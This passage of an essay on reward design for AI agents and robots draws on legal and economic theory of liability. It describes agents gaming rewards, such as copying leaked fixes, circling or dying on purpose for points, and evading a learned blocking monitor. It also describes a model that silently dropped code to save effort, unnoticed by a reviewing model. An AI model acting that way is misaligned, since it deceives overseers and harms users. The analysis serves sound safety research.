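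Criminal law can be lenient in the same way. Under a New York statute, people accused of an attempted crime have a defence if they voluntarily and completely gave it up and so avoided committing it. If stopping was not enough, they must also have taken further steps to prevent the crime. The law can therefore punish someone the police interrupt but spare someone who changes their mind.

A developer could cancel the penalty if the agent restores what it damaged, as SafeLife did for restored cells. But this doesn't work well for leaked answers, because the agent can't unread them. It could read the fix, appear to return to the rules and then write the same fix itself. Xiaomi used a different method to teach its models to turn back from cheating. Before reinforcement learning, it took examples of cheating, had the model identify the faulty reasoning and rewrite that step, and then trained on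 the corrected versions.

### The cost of false alarms

*Wrongful convictions and the punishment of attempts* (Mungan, 2015) argues that the case for punishing attempts is weaker if doing so leads to more wrongful convictions. In the paper's models, the law should punish attempts less often than earlier work suggested, and usually less severely than completed crimes.

False alarms do less harm when the penalty is a cancelled reward than when it is a charge of k. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags 10% of honest runs, and 2% of honest runs succeed. Out of 1,000 honest runs, the monitor flags about 100, and about 98 of those had failed anyway. Cancelling the reward has no effect on those 98, but a charge of k would apply to all 100.

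If f is the share of honest runs that the monitor wrongly flags, honest work earns q(1 − f) − fk. The charge k must be large enough to make cheating worse than honest work, but small enough that honest work still scores above zero. If honest work scored below zero, the agent would do better by not trying, assuming the monitor never flags an agent that does nothing. The table gives both limits for the original example.

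| Honest runs wrongly flagged | Smallest charge that stops cheating from paying | Largest charge that keeps honest work above zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.044 | no limit |
| 1% | 0.045 | 1.98 |
| 10% | 0.053 | 0.18 |
| 30% | 0.077 | 0.047 |

At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the developer still has a fair range of charges to choose from. Above about 23%, no charge works, because any charge large enough to stop cheating from being worthwhile also makes honest attempts score worse than doing nothing. If the charge is very large, even a good monitor may raise too many false alarms. With a charge ten times the prize, a false-alarm rate of 0.2% would make honest work on this task not worth attempting.

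False alarms may also be more common in failed runs, because there is less evidence. When a cheat succeeds, the grader can compare the submitted patch with the published fix, but a failed run may contain only suspicious steps. Xiaomi lists one case in which the agent looked up which newer versions of a package existed, as a first step towards copying the fix. An honest agent might run the same command to check compatibility. Mungan concludes that incomplete attempts usually deserve less punishment than complete ones. A developer could apply this by penalizing a suspicious search less than a copied answer.

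## When finishing the task pays less than giving up

When a success-only penalty has no upper limit, the deductions for harm may add up to more than the reward for finishing, so the agent scores better by failing. Cancelling the reward instead avoids this, because a completed run then never scores below a failed one.

### The break-even point

Suppose an agent earns 10 points for finishing a task, loses 1 point per unit of harm, and has already caused 12 units. If it finishes, it scores 10 − 12 = −2 under either penalty. Under a success-only penalty, it scores 0 if it stops, so the agent scores higher by stopping. Under an unconditional penalty, stopping scores −12, so it scores higher by finishing.

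In general, finishing scores b − λH under either penalty. Stopping scores 0 under the success-only penalty and −λH under the unconditional one. The gain from finishing is therefore b − λH under the success-only penalty and b under the unconditional one, which penalizes the harm whether or not the agent finishes. Under the success-only penalty, this gain reaches zero when the harm equals b/λ, which is 10 units here.

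| Harm already done | Score for finishing, either penalty | Gain from finishing, success-only | Gain from finishing, unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 12 | −2 | −2 | 10 |
| 30 | −20 | −20 | 10 |

Beyond the break-even point, further harm doesn't lower the agent's score. An agent that has done 12 units of damage and is going to give up scores 0 whether it does no more damage or another 100 units. An unconditional penalty would deduct 100 points for those 100 units.

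Just below the break-even point, the agent has little reason to finish. After 9 units of harm, finishing earns 1 point. If the last step would do 2 more units, finishing would score −1, so the agent does better by stopping, which scores 0. The owner would want it to finish, because the completed task is worth 10, the last step adds only 2 units of harm, and stopping doesn't undo the first 9. Under the unconditional penalty, the agent would also prefer to finish, because finishing scores −1 and stopping scores −9.

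An agent that can foresee the harm may not start, just as a salvage crew paid only for success may turn down an unpromising job. An unconditional penalty can also discourage an agent from starting, as it did in SafeLife, but it gives the agent no reason to quit over harm it has already done.

GRPO would pass this incentive on to the agent. For example, a group of four rollouts might contain a harmless success, a run that finished the task after 12 units of harm, a run that gave up after 12 units of harm, and a harmless failure.

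| Run | Success-only reward | Advantage | Unconditional reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean success | 10 | +1.71 | 10 | +1.41 |
| Finished after 12 units of harm | −2 | −0.85 | −2 | −0.13 |
| Stopped after 12 units of harm | 0 | −0.43 | −12 | −1.41 |
| Clean failure | 0 | −0.43 | 0 | +0.13 |

Under the success-only penalty, training discourages a harmful run twice as strongly when it finishes the task as when it stops after the same damage. GRPO applies a run's advantage to all its tokens, so it also discourages the harmful steps in the finished run. The agent could respond by doing less harm, by stopping after harm, or both. It can learn to stop after harm but finish harmless runs if its context, such as the output of its commands, shows that the harm has happened.

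Many designers avoid this problem by keeping the largest possible penalty below the prize. Arora and Zanette keep α below 1, and *RetroAgent* caps both of its penalties. Perhaps for this reason, none of the experiments below was designed to test whether an agent gives up when finishing would score less than failing. They provide evidence about weaker effects, in which training discourages some successful runs or teaches the agent to put in less work.

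### Giving up, easing off and stopping for good reason

An agent might fail deliberately, having worked out from what it knows about the scoring that finishing would lower its score. Training can also give an agent a habit of stopping after it causes harm, without any such calculation, because runs that stopped scored better. A developer could try to distinguish the two by changing what the agent is told about the scoring, which should affect deliberate failure but leave a trained habit mostly intact.

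A broader habit is to put less effort into every task, such as by skipping checks or answering without looking anything up. The agent still submits an answer and may not be giving up success to gain anything else. It has learned that the low-effort method usually works, and it also uses that method on tasks where it doesn't.

Sometimes the developer wants the agent to stop. Suppose the agent has done no harm, but finishing would require deleting a database, which counts as 12 units. Finishing would score −2 under either penalty and stopping would score 0, so both penalties correctly favour stopping. The penalties differ only in whether past harm affects the choice. If finishing is certain to succeed, stopping scores higher under an unconditional penalty when the harm still to come exceeds b/λ, and under a success-only penalty when past and future harm together exceed b/λ.

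If an agent has done 6 units of harm and finishing would do 6 more, the success-only penalty favours stopping, although finishing would bring the owner a net benefit of 4. After a serious accident, the agent may still be right to stop at once and tell the owner, because carrying on could overwrite recoverable files. An unconditional penalty would count this future harm if the monitor could measure it.

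### Correct answers that training discourages

Training can discourage a successful run even when finishing scores higher than giving up. If the harmful finisher in the group above had done 9 units of harm instead of 12, it would have scored 1, more than either failure. But the group's average would have been 2.75, giving the run an advantage of −0.42. Training would make that run less likely, though it would discourage the failures more.

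Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *DRPO* that this effect explains why length penalties reduce accuracy. Their example is a group of three correct and three wrong answers, scored with Arora and Zanette's reward. The table gives the advantages with no length penalty, with the penalty they used (α = 1), and with a milder one (α = 0.2).

| Answer | Tokens | Advantage, no penalty | Reward, α = 1 | Advantage, α = 1 | Advantage, α = 0.2 |
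|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2,000 | +1.00 | 0.73 | +1.58 | +1.09 |
| Correct | 2,500 | +1.00 | 0.60 | +1.15 | +1.04 |
| Correct | 4,000 | +1.00 | 0.20 | −0.18 | +0.86 |
| Each wrong answer | 2,800 to 3,800 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.85 | −1.00 |

With α = 1, the longest correct answer scores 0.20, below the group's average of 0.255, so its advantage is negative. (Li and colleagues give the advantage as −0.17 because they calculate the standard deviation slightly differently.) Arora and Zanette's rule of keeping correct answers above wrong ones doesn't prevent this, because the answer still outscores every wrong one.

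This example uses an unusually strong penalty. In this group, the longest correct answer scores above average until α reaches about 0.9, while Arora and Zanette's largest value was 0.4. With milder penalties, the effect appears only when nearly every answer is correct. Suppose α is 0.2, a long correct answer scores 0.84, and correct answers average 0.9. In a group of 16 with 14 correct, the average is 0.79, below the long answer's score. With 15 correct, the average rises to 0.844, and the long answer falls just below it.

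On a hard task with a single success, that success always scores above average if it scores above zero. Long correct answers therefore get a negative advantage mostly on tasks that the agent already does well. This may limit the damage, but the agent can still lose careful methods while training on easy questions and then need them on hard ones.

Li and colleagues' method compares the lengths of correct answers only with one another. Each correct answer gets a positive weight, so training reinforces all of them, though longer ones less. With the method's mildest setting and a maximum length of 8,000 tokens, the three correct answers above would get weights of about 1.21, 1.06 and 0.73.

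Li and colleagues compared their method with Arora and Zanette's reward by training a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems. Their method cut the average answer by 51%, from 3,053 tokens to 1,502, with a 2.6% loss in accuracy. Arora and Zanette's reward cut it by 38%, with a 7.1% loss. Each change is relative to the same method without a length reward. The results favour Li and colleagues' method, but don't show that negative advantages caused the larger loss in accuracy. The two methods use different training algorithms. Li and colleagues also tried α only up to 0.2, with eight answers per group, and at those settings a correct answer can fall below average only if all eight are correct.

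Peng and colleagues blame the way wrong answers lower the group's average. If ρ is the share of correct answers, L̄ is their average length and γ is the penalty per token, a correct answer of L tokens has this advantage before any division by the standard deviation:

advantage = (1 − ρ) − γ(L − ρL̄)

The last bracket compares the answer's length with ρL̄ instead of L̄. If half the answers are correct and the correct ones average 3,000 tokens, it compares the length with 1,500 tokens rather than 3,000. Peng and colleagues conclude that training penalizes correct answers too heavily.

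The formula supports a weaker conclusion. For a correct answer of average length, the advantage reduces to (1 − ρ)(1 − γL̄), which is positive whenever such an answer earns a positive reward. With a γ of 0.0001, the 3,000-token answer has an advantage of +0.35, compared with +0.50 without a penalty, and the advantage turns negative only beyond 6,500 tokens. Wrong answers also don't change the gap between two correct ones, which depends only on γ and the difference in length.

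In their experiments, a plain length penalty reduced accuracy most on easy problems. With DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model, accuracy on grade-school maths was 76.1% with the penalty and 85.1% after training without one, and the average answer fell from 1,921 tokens to 421. On the 2025 AIME competition, accuracy was 23.3% with the penalty and 25.0% without. DeepScaleR lost 10 points on grade-school maths, where its answers shrank to 224 tokens, and 3.3 points on the AIME. This fits the idea that discouraging correct answers matters mainly on easy tasks. But only the penalized version divided advantages by the standard deviation, which strengthens even a small penalty when all the answers are correct.

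Peng and colleagues then removed parts of their method one at a time. When they put wrong answers back into the comparison, AIME accuracy fell from 26.5% to 25.4%, while accuracy on the easier MATH problems rose slightly. When they stopped reducing the penalty on hard questions, AIME accuracy fell to 21.9%. So the strength of the penalty on hard questions seems to matter more than whether wrong answers are included. Including wrong answers also made answers longer, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that including them makes the length penalty too harsh.

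### Shortcuts learned from brevity

In early 2026, two researchers used Arora and Zanette's reward to look for side effects of length penalties outside maths. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model, on 2,400 maths problems, then tested it on other tasks. In one test, they gave it a text of about 2,500 tokens with one misspelling, "independant", and asked how many spelling errors the text contained.

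The original model recited the text and checked each word, and it answered correctly 94% of the time. After 100 training steps with α = 0.4, it was correct 84% of the time. In half of its wrong answers, it had considered whole paragraphs at a time and reported no errors. When prompted to work step by step, it returned to checking every word. The model could still use the careful method but had become less likely to use it.

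With 100 attempts per model, the 10-point drop is a little over two standard errors, so chance is an unlikely but not negligible explanation. The comparison is with the model before any of this training, so some of the drop could come from the maths training itself rather than the length penalty.

A test on code showed more clearly what the model had stopped doing. The researchers asked it to move one method out of a class and return the complete program. After longer training with a stronger penalty, the model usually wrote the new function correctly, but often stopped copying the class when it reached the place where the old method had been. On two of the tasks, it left out later methods, none of which needed changes. When the researchers reordered the code so that a later method did need a change, performance fully recovered. A second model read the first model's reasoning but could not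 detect the decision to leave code out.

These failures look like a trained habit of saving effort. A correct answer always earned more reward than a wrong one, so the model could not increase its reward by failing. A user who pasted the shortened program over the original would still lose working code.

The same study also found some benefits, and several measures changed little. Accuracy on the 2025 AIME held steady during training. On multiple-choice questions with a planted hint, the penalized models more often wrote in their reasoning that they had relied on the hint. In one model, shorter answers alone accounted for only about 41% of that increase. On 100 real user requests, responses differed little in hallucinations, confusion, tone or amount of information, as rated by a judging model. The penalty made refusals of fraud-related requests terser, but overall refusal rates changed little.

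### Penalties on tool calls

An agent that reasons too briefly may overlook information it already has, while one that makes too few tool calls may never get the information it needs. *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) introduced OTC, a method that trains agents to make fewer calls by comparing the number in each run with the fewest made in any correct run in its group.

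OTC's effect on accuracy is mixed. *AdaTIR* (Fang and Sun, 2026) reports that OTC cut a small maths model's average number of tool calls on the 2025 AIME from 2.3 to 1.1, while accuracy fell from 23.3% to 20.0%, a difference of one question out of 30.

Fang and Sun also tested their own penalty on calls, which applies only to correct answers, and only when more than a fifth of the group is correct. If every answer in a group is correct, the number of calls alone determines the advantages, and any answer that used more calls than average gets a negative advantage, which they call "sign reversal". To fix this, they calculate the advantage for correctness and the advantage for using few calls separately, then limit the second so that it rarely outweighs the first.

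| Training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Correct out of 60 | Average calls, 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty on calls | 26.7% | 26.7% | 16 | 0.90 and 0.97 |
| Penalty added to the reward | 30.0% | 20.0% | 15 | 0.33 and 0.27 |
| Penalty with limited advantage | 33.3% | 26.7% | 18 | 0.50 and 0.70 |

The plain penalty lost two questions in one year's competition and gained one in the other, so these scores are weak evidence about accuracy. The training curves are better evidence for the remedy. With the plain penalty, the updates exploded near step 1,100 and training collapsed, while the limited version stayed stable. In a larger test, the remedy cut a 7-billion-parameter model's calls on grade-school maths from 0.83 to 0.02 per question and accuracy rose from 91.0% to 92.8%, so the model evidently hadn't needed those calls.

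Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-PO*, found larger losses with OTC on questions that need a web search. They trained Qwen3.5 models of three sizes with their own version of the method. The 4-billion-parameter model made far fewer tool calls on four sets of questions that each require several facts, and its success rate fell on all four sets.

| Test set | Success before OTC | Success after OTC |
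|---|---|---|
| 2Wiki | 66.0% | 52.0% |
| HotpotQA | 45.2% | 30.6% |
| MuSiQue | 21.4% | 15.6% |
| Bamboogle | 47.2% | 33.6% |

On GAIA, the same training halved the model's calls without lowering its success rate, which was 27.5% before training and 28.1% after. Ye and colleagues suggest that runs on the shorter questions contain few unnecessary calls, so a large cut soon removes necessary ones. The 27-billion-parameter model cut its calls further, to 0.01 per run after step 300 of training, so it almost always answered without searching. Once no run in a group makes any calls, the number of calls no longer distinguishes the runs, and there are no successful searches to reinforce.

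Ye and colleagues' own method sets a budget of calls for each task before training begins. A successful run always scores higher than a failed one, but a failed run earns partial credit for the evidence it found. On GAIA, the low-effort setting cut the 9-billion-parameter model's calls from 8.26 to 3.42 per question, while its success rate stayed at about 40%. More than half of that reduction came from runs that had previously reached the 20-call limit. Almost all of those runs had ended in a wrong answer, so stopping them earlier lost few correct ones.

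Calls fell by 57.5% on 37 questions that the model answered correctly in every run both before and after training, so the agent also became more efficient when it succeeded. But a judging model classed about 21% of the removed calls as necessary. On the four sets of shorter questions, the 9-billion-parameter model succeeded less often than before training, even at its high-effort setting.

A penalty on tool calls can also improve accuracy. *ToolSciVer* (2026) describes an agent that checks scientific claims against papers and figures. Adding OTC's efficiency term raised its accuracy by 4.24 points on one benchmark and 5.14 on another, while average calls fell from 1.05 to 0.74 and answers became half as long. These results suggest that the effect on accuracy depends on how many of the agent's calls were unnecessary. A developer can check this by testing the agent on tasks that require its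 tools.

### Older agents that avoided finishing

Two well-known game-playing agents avoided completing their tasks for a different reason. Their games gave more reward for doing something else. One was the boat-racing agent from the first section, which circled to hit the same targets instead of finishing. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), its game, CoastRunners, gave no points for progress around the course. The agent caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored about 20% more than human players on average.

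CoastRunners had no success-only penalty, because the agent lost nothing by finishing except the chance to keep collecting points. But the agent faced a similar choice. If it scores 12 points by circling and 10 by finishing, it should circle, just as it should stop if finishing scores −2 and stopping scores 0. A developer who removed every penalty from finishing would still have to check what the agent could score by not finishing.

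*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes agents that learned to die on purpose in the game Road Runner. They let the pursuing Coyote kill them at a precise moment on Level 1, so that the game sent them back to repeat part of that level. They earned more points there than on Level 2, which takes a long time to master. Here too, the game did not penalize agents for completing the level.

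Saunders and colleagues tried to prevent these deaths with a second program, trained on a person's decisions about which moves to block. The program stopped the usual trick, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. The agent ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote, in a position that the blocking program apparently didn't classify as dangerous. It then died almost as often as an unsupervised agent, which died about 0.005 times per frame. After the researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training data and retrained the program, the average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

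Saunders and colleagues also let the agent die on Level 1 and penalized it for each death. The penalty was 15,000 points larger than the best score the agent could otherwise achieve, so dying could never be worthwhile. Deaths became much rarer than without supervision, but they didn't stop, and at times the agent got stuck in a way of playing that killed it quickly. A similar penalty in the game Pong also failed to eliminate the forbidden move, which they attributed to forgetting. Once the agent had learned to avoid the move, it rarely experienced the penalty, and further training gradually eroded what it had learned.

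## Liability that stops at what the wrongdoer owns

Under accident law, a person or company that causes more damage than it can pay for escapes the rest of the penalty. Economists call such a wrongdoer judgment-proof. Some designers of robot training deliberately build a similar limit into their rewards, with a floor that stops penalties from pushing the score below zero.

### The judgment-proof problem

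Courts mostly use one of two rules for accidents. Under strict liability, injurers pay for any harm they cause, however careful they were. Under negligence, they pay only if they took less than due care, the level of care the law requires.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that both rules can fail when the harm exceeds what the injurer owns. An injurer with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because the payment is $30,000 either way. Such injurers may take too little care and engage in activities they should avoid. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

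In the model, an injurer chooses a level of care, x, measured by its cost. The chance of an accident, a(x), falls as x rises, and an accident does harm h. The best level of care for society minimizes

x + a(x) · h

Under strict liability, an injurer with assets y who cares only about average outcomes minimizes

x + a(x) · min(y, h)

If y is less than h, the harm drops out of the second formula, and only the injurer's assets matter.

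Suppose an accident does $100,000 of harm and has a 10% chance of happening if the injurer takes no care. Each $1,000 spent on care cuts the remaining chance by about 63%, so the chance after spending x dollars is a(x) = 0.1 · e^(−x/1,000). The injurer keeps spending on care until another dollar reduces expected liability by only a dollar.

| Injurer's assets | Care under strict liability | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Care under negligence |
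|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $0 | 10% | $10,000 | $0 |
| $30,000 | $1,099 | 3.3% | $3,333 | $1,099 |
| $50,000 | $1,609 | 2% | $2,000 | $2,303 |
| $100,000 | $2,303 | 1% | $1,000 | $2,303 |

Under strict liability, the injurer with $30,000 takes less than half the ideal amount of care and causes accidents more than three times as often as the one with $100,000. Anyone with $10,000 or less takes no care.

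A negligence rule does better in the third row. If the court sets due care at the ideal $2,303, an injurer who takes it escapes liability instead of just making an accident less likely. With $50,000 in assets, the cheapest way to be negligent costs $2,609 ($1,609 in care plus an expected payment of $1,000), so the injurer takes due care. With $30,000, being negligent costs only $2,099, so the injurer stays negligent. Injurers switch to due care when their assets reach about $36,800, far below the $100,000 of possible harm.

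However, the negligence rule works only if the court can tell how much care the injurer took. It also does little to discourage risky activities, because a careful injurer pays nothing for the accidents that still happen.

### When precautions use up the assets

These calculations treat care as effort, which doesn't reduce the injurer's wealth. If care costs money, the court can seize only what remains, y − x. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) refers to work by Beard (1990) on this complication. Care becomes cheaper for the injurer, because after a ruinous accident the money spent on it would have gone to the victim anyway. In theory, a poor injurer could even take too much care.

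For example, suppose a firm with $90,000 has a 60% chance of causing $100,000 of harm, and could reduce this to 50% by spending $15,000. The precaution costs more than the $10,000 of expected harm it prevents. But the firm buys it anyway, because it keeps $37,500 on average with the precaution (half of $75,000) and $36,000 without it (40% of $90,000).

Shavell notes that the effect matters less when accidents are unlikely. In the earlier example, paying for care in money lowers the amount of care chosen by the injurer with $30,000 only from $1,099 to $1,095. Care is slightly cheaper, but the injurer also has slightly less to lose. A reward floor can have a similar effect in training, since spending computing time on a backup doesn't lower the score of a run that will score zero anyway.

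### Insolvency and task failure compared

The table compares what an insolvent injurer pays with what an agent loses under a success-only penalty, assuming the stated charge equals the harm in both cases.

| Harm done | Injurer with $30,000 | Agent that completes its task | Agent that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $0 |
| $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 | $0 |
| $100,000 | $30,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
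| $1,000,000 | $30,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |

Insolvency caps the charge, so the injurer pays in full for harm up to $30,000 and nothing for harm beyond that. Under a success-only penalty, task failure removes the entire charge, even when the harm is small. Insolvency always protects the injurer from part of the cost of the worst accidents, but a success-only penalty does so only if those accidents also make the task fail.

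Limited assets and success-only penalties can reduce the expected penalty for harm by the same proportion. If an injurer's assets are worth 30% of the harm an accident could cause, its expected liability is 30% of the full amount. An agent with a 30% chance of success likewise faces 30% of the expected penalty it would face if failed runs were also penalized, provided its method does equal harm in successful and failed runs.

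A larger stated penalty helps when the penalty applies only on success, but not when the wrongdoer already can't pay the full amount. Doubling a success-only penalty doubles the weight the agent effectively gives to harm, though it also lowers the amount of harm at which finishing is no longer worthwhile. Raising damages from $100,000 to $200,000 makes no difference to someone who has $30,000.

### Gambling for resurrection

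The owners of a company close to bankruptcy may also gain from a bad bet. If the bet succeeds, they keep what is left after the company pays its debts. If it fails, the company goes bankrupt and the creditors bear most of the loss. Economists call this gambling for resurrection.

Suppose a company owes $100 million and can make a bet with a 20% chance of gaining $50 million and an 80% chance of losing $40 million. On average the bet loses $22 million. The table shows what the owners and creditors can expect, in millions of dollars.

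| Company's assets | Owners, no bet | Owners, with bet | Creditors, no bet | Creditors, with bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 78 | 100 | 100 |
| 105 | 5 | 11 | 100 | 72 |

The healthy company's owners would lose the full $22 million on average, so they should refuse. The weak company's owners would gain $6 million on average because the creditors would lose $28 million. With these numbers, the bet benefits the owners whenever the company's assets are below $112.5 million.

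An agent can face the same choice. Suppose the agent from the earlier break-even example, which scores −2 if it finishes after 12 units of harm and 0 if it stops, could also try a risky repair. The repair has a 5% chance of undoing all the damage and completing the task for the full 10 points. Otherwise, it fails and does another 100 units of harm. If the penalty counts only damage that remains at the end, the repair is worth 0.5 points on average, more than finishing or stopping. Under an unconditional penalty, the repair would average about −106 points, compared with −12 for stopping and −2 for finishing.

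It's less clear how often real companies gamble in this way. Shavell describes banking research that often assumes the government insures depositors at a price that doesn't reflect the bank's risk. Such insurance gives banks a reason to make risky loans, and regulators a reason to require a minimum amount of capital. But Shavell also lists other reasons for capital requirements. Depositors usually can't tell how likely a bank is to fail, and one failure may cause others. The requirements are therefore weak evidence that failing banks gamble.

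A record of risky loans at failed banks wouldn't show that financial trouble led the banks to gamble, because risky loans can also cause the trouble. Researchers would need to show that banks took worse risks after they got into trouble. Some restraint is also likely, because managers may lose their jobs if the company collapses and lenders can restrict what a struggling borrower does.

### Reward floors in robotics

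Robot designers often train walking robots in simulation, giving a small reward at every time step for moving at the commanded speed. They subtract penalties for things like jerky movements, heavy motor use and collisions. An episode usually ends early if the robot falls.

At first the robot moves badly, and the penalties can outweigh the reward. If its net reward averages −0.3 per step, surviving for 1,000 steps scores −300, while falling after 10 steps scores −3. Training could then teach it to fall over immediately. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) warns that ending episodes early can harm learning when the positive and negative parts of the reward are badly balanced.

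One solution is to set a floor of zero on the total reward. LeggedGym-Ex, a training framework based on the earlier legged_gym, does this with an option called only_positive_rewards, which is on by default according to its *legged_robot_config.py*. According to *legged_robot.py*, the program applies the floor before adding any penalty for ending the episode, so the floor doesn't cancel that penalty, but the penalty is zero by default.

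A reader could easily miss a floor in a published reward. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) introduced legged_gym and used it to train a four-legged robot to walk on flat ground in under four minutes. They describe the reward as a weighted sum of nine terms, six of them penalties, and don't mention a floor. A reader has to check the code to find out whether a penalty had any effect in the worst moments.

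*Shape Your Body* (2026), which trains one controller for 50 simulated robots, states its floor. The robot can earn up to 3 points for following commands and loses 2 for each collision between parts of its own body. It can also earn two bonuses of 0.05 each for staying upright, one inside the floor and one outside it. The table leaves out the other penalties and the scaling by time step, and is based on the assumption that the penalties are at full strength.

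| Collisions in the step | Robot following commands perfectly | Robot earning half the points for commands |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.10 | 1.60 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The better robot loses nothing for a third collision, and the worse robot loses nothing for a second. The reward for following commands corresponds to the injurer's assets, so a robot doing badly at its task has less to lose.

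This floor applies at each step, not to the whole episode. A robot that earns 3 points per step for 900 steps and then does 100 points' worth of damage in one step loses only that step's 3 points. A floor on the episode's total would allow the full deduction of 100. The per-step floor is like a rule that lets a court seize only what the injurer earned in the second the accident happened.

Some designers avoid a hard floor by multiplying the two parts of the reward:

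reward = task reward × exp(c × sum of penalties)

The sum of penalties is negative, so the exponential is between 0 and 1. Ji, Mun and colleagues (2022), in *Concurrent Training of a Control Policy and a State Estimator*, used this form with c = 0.2 to train a four-legged robot that ran at about 3.5 metres per second on a slippery plate. They chose it to keep the reward positive and discourage the robot from ending the episode early. Margolis and Agrawal (2022), in *Walk These Ways*, also used it, with c = 0.02, because they were concerned that a robot overwhelmed by penalties "might abandon its task or choose an early termination".

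With c = 0.02 and a task reward of 1, penalties totalling 10 reduce the reward to 0.82, and penalties totalling 100 reduce it to 0.14. While the task reward is positive, extra harm always lowers the result, unlike under a floor. But if the task reward is only 0.1, the first 10 points of penalties subtract 0.018 instead of 0.18, and if it is zero, they subtract nothing. The formula is a gradual version of the success-only penalty, because the reduction for a given amount of harm is proportional to how well the robot is doing its task.

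A designer can still penalize the most serious failures separately. Ji and colleagues deducted 10 points, outside the exponential, whenever any part of the robot except its knees and feet touched the ground. In *SafeExplorer* (2026), the reward for a simulated Go1 robot cannot go below zero, and the main experiments include no penalty for falling. The final step of a fall scores 0, and the robot loses only the reward it could have earned by staying up.

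*Robust Reinforcement Learning-Based Locomotion for Resource-Constrained Quadrupeds with Exteroceptive Sensing* (2025) uses a softer limit, multiplying any negative total by 0.25. A step that would have scored −4 scores −1, so further penalties still count, at a quarter of their stated size. This weakens the incentive to fall over but doesn't remove it, because a bad step still scores below zero.

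Robot designers can also prevent early termination without leaving any harm unpenalized. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* suggests either a penalty for ending the episode or a bonus for every step the robot survives. In the example above, a bonus of 0.5 per step would raise the average from −0.3 to 0.2, so staying up would be better than falling, and every collision would still incur its full penalty. The difficulty is choosing a bonus large enough to work throughout training.

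Training also stalls where the reward is flat, because no small change raises it. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) shows this in a simulation that didn't involve robots. A model learned how confident to be in an answer, and was supposed to answer only if its confidence reached 0.75. When the score was flat below that threshold, the learned confidence could get stuck at 0.7499. If training included a strong term that held the model close to its starting point, the confidence stayed above the threshold and the model wrongly answered. The flat score never led to better results than the original score.

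Robot training is noisier than this, and some attempts usually score above the floor, so a floor rarely removes the whole signal. The robotics papers show why designers use a floor, but none compares the damage done by robots trained with and without one, so they don't show that it makes robots careless. Collisions in simulation also break nothing, so it is reasonable to put learning to walk first.

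### Bonds, minimum assets and compulsory insurance

Larger damages don't help when the injurer can't pay, so legal remedies are designed to ensure that enough money is available before any accident happens. The simplest is a minimum asset requirement, which bars anyone who owns less than a set amount from the activity.

Shavell's 2005 article shows that an asset requirement can exclude people whose participation would benefit society. In the earlier example, someone with $10,000 takes no care, causes $10,000 of expected harm and expects to pay $1,000. If the activity is worth $5,000 to them, they will take part, and society loses $5,000. If it is worth $12,000, society gains $2,000 even though they take no care. An asset requirement of $20,000 would keep them out in both cases.

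For the same reason, Shavell finds that the best minimum asset requirement is always lower than the full harm a person could cause. Someone who owns $99,000 and could cause $100,000 of harm already has nearly the right incentives, so excluding people like this mostly prevents worthwhile activity.

Insurance lets people take part without owning the full amount, but those who most need it have little reason to buy it. Shavell pointed out in 1986 that an injurer with $30,000 who bought $100,000 of cover would spend seven-tenths of the premium on liability they would not otherwise have to pay. In his model, people who dislike risk buy cover only if they own enough, and people who are indifferent to risk don't buy it at all. This is one argument for making insurance compulsory.

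Shavell's later article gives the example of a person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, they expect to pay $1,000. If the law makes them buy $500,000 of cover at a fair price, the premium is $5,000, closer to the expected harm of $10,000. They are then less likely to take up an activity whose benefits don't justify its risks. But someone who can't afford the premium may have to give up a worthwhile activity.

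The effect of insurance on care depends on whether the insurer can observe how careful the person is. Without insurance, reducing the chance of an accident by a tenth of a percentage point saves this person $100 in expected payments. If the insurer can observe the improvement, it cuts the premium by $500. If it can't, the premium stays the same, and the person has less of their own money at stake because they have already spent some on insurance. With full cover, they would have no financial reason to be careful. Shavell concludes that compulsory insurance can be worse than a minimum asset requirement when insurers can't observe care.

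A bond works in a similar way. Before starting work, a firm deposits money or buys a guarantee from another company, and a regulator can claim the money if the firm leaves damage behind. A deposit stops the owners from taking that money out before an accident, so the firm still has something to lose. A developer could also start each training run by giving the agent points it can lose. A guarantor has to pay if the regulator claims the money, so it has a reason to charge careless firms more or refuse them.

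Some of the best field evidence comes from Texas, where oil and gas producers could sometimes use bankruptcy to avoid paying for environmental damage. A 2001 law required them to buy private insurance for damage beyond their own assets, according to the American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Featured Chart*. Insurers based premiums on each company's safety record and ability to cover environmental costs, so careful producers could pay less.

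Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, compared how small and large producers responded to the law. If bankruptcy had been protecting small firms from the cost of their risks, the law should have affected them most. Large firms could already pay for more of the damage they caused, so Boomhower used them to account for other changes in the industry, such as changes in oil prices. The comparison would be misleading if those changes affected small firms differently from large ones.

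After the change, small firms produced less and their environmental results improved substantially. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. Some high-cost production stopped, but Boomhower notes that its cost to society may have exceeded its benefits.

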